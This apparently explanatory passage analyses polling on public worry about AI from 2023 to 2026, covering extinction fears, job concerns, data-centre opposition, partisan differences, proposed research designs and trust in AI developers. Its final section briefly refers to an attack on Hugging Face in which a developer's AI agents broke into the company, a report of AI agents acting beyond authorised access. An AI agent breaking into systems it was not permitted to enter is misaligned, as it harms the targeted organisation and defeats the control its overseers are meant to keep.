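Britain had a similar jump in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, a question YouGov had asked for six years. By May 2026, much of the worry was about money. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, half expected something worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

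### Did the coverage cause the concern?

YouGov connected the British rise with the extinction statement and the headlines about it. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits the spread of ChatGPT, which millions of people first tried in those months, so we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

The American figures from 2023 are harder to reconcile with the idea that headlines drive fear. YouGov found 46% concerned on 3 April, just after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay. In November, after Hinton's warning and the extinction statement, the figure was three points lower. Perhaps the first warnings had already frightened everyone who could be frightened, or the effect of the later ones had worn off by November.

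September 2026 should have been a better test because coverage was so heavy. The result of Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% at the end of September. Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times noted that this was the highest share since the question began in March, but a three-point rise could be due to chance in samples of this size.

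Neither question was about extinction, though. Someone whom Coxon had convinced that AI might kill everybody by 2030 could still find it useful for planning meals. The extinction questions in the September polls seem to have been new, so there are no August figures to compare them with. This is a common weakness in the evidence, because pollsters tend to ask about extinction when it is in the news and not in quieter months.

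The political split is also hard to explain by coverage alone. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often, yet it was liberals who grew more worried. Readers may have been responding to politicians rather than to the amount of coverage. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings, which gave conservatives who trust him a reason to do the same. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies because they associated the companies with Trump.

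Personal experience may also explain people's views of AI. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, a much more positive view than the general public's. But disapproval grew as use spread, when it should have fallen if using AI made people like it. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. People who already like AI are probably more willing to use it, which would explain why regular users are more positive even if using it doesn't change their opinion. Familiarity doesn't always reassure people either. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

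Data centres had become unpopular long before Coxon resigned. In March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed having one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that this opposition and the fear of extinction are two separate forms of hostility to the same industry. Respondents' reasons support that view, though the two may still reinforce each other, as Lichtenberg suggested.

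Worry about jobs looks like the strongest alternative to news about extinction as an explanation for growing pessimism about AI. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026, slightly more than the rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good. CBS News found that people's views of AI were linked to their fears about jobs, but not closely to their age or party. In August 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of respondents worried about AI putting too many people permanently out of work, and even more, 77%, worried about political chaos, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*.

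Polls differ on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. YouGov asks workers whether they are concerned about AI costing them their own job, hours or pay, and the share who say yes has stayed within two points of 35% since 2023. Quinnipiac, which asked workers whether AI might make their jobs obsolete, found a rise from 21% to 30% in one year. If YouGov is right, people have become more pessimistic about other people's work but not about their own. Few of them can have learned about other people's work from experience, so the news may also be responsible for some of the fear about jobs.

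### How to separate the causes

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured only the immediate effect of a few headlines. To study the effect of months of ordinary news, researchers could survey the same few thousand people every month to see who changed their mind and when. With permission, they would record which articles those people opened, because people don't reliably remember what they have read. They would ask about extinction in the same words every time, whether or not it was in the news.

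Companies announce data centres in different counties in different months, so researchers could use such a panel to compare people near a new site with similar people in counties not yet chosen. They could also compare translators and programmers with plumbers, whose work AI has affected less. When a warning like Coxon's appears without notice, they could compare people who happened to answer the day before with people who answered the day after.

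People choose their news, so those who click on an article about extinction may have been anxious already. Only random assignment gets around this. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White showed in 2017 that researchers can do it with real journalism. They got 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in weeks picked at random, then measured what people discussed on social media. Researchers could repeat the method with stories about AI and follow it with a survey, if enough editors cooperated.

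### What people know about the developers

No pollster seems to have asked Americans a factual question about what a particular AI developer has done. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest, with 54% saying they did not know enough about the AI industry's leaders to say whether those leaders represented their interests. That poll came more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

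Asking people how much they know is a poor substitute for testing them. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and compared people who used AI more and less. "Use appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge," their colleague Katherine Ognyanova said in the university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). The 69% who said they had followed the news about a slowdown may include many people who felt informed but could not have named a company that had paused anything.

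Americans have much firmer opinions of the leaders of AI companies. By September 2026, 45% had no trust in them at all, another 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought these leaders were marketing their products.

The question about trust groups all the companies together, so it can't show whether the public distinguishes a developer that reports its failures from one that doesn't. A pollster could find out by asking, for example, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, or whether Anthropic still promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind. If most people got these wrong and distrusted every company equally, their distrust would have little to do with what reporters had uncovered about any one company.
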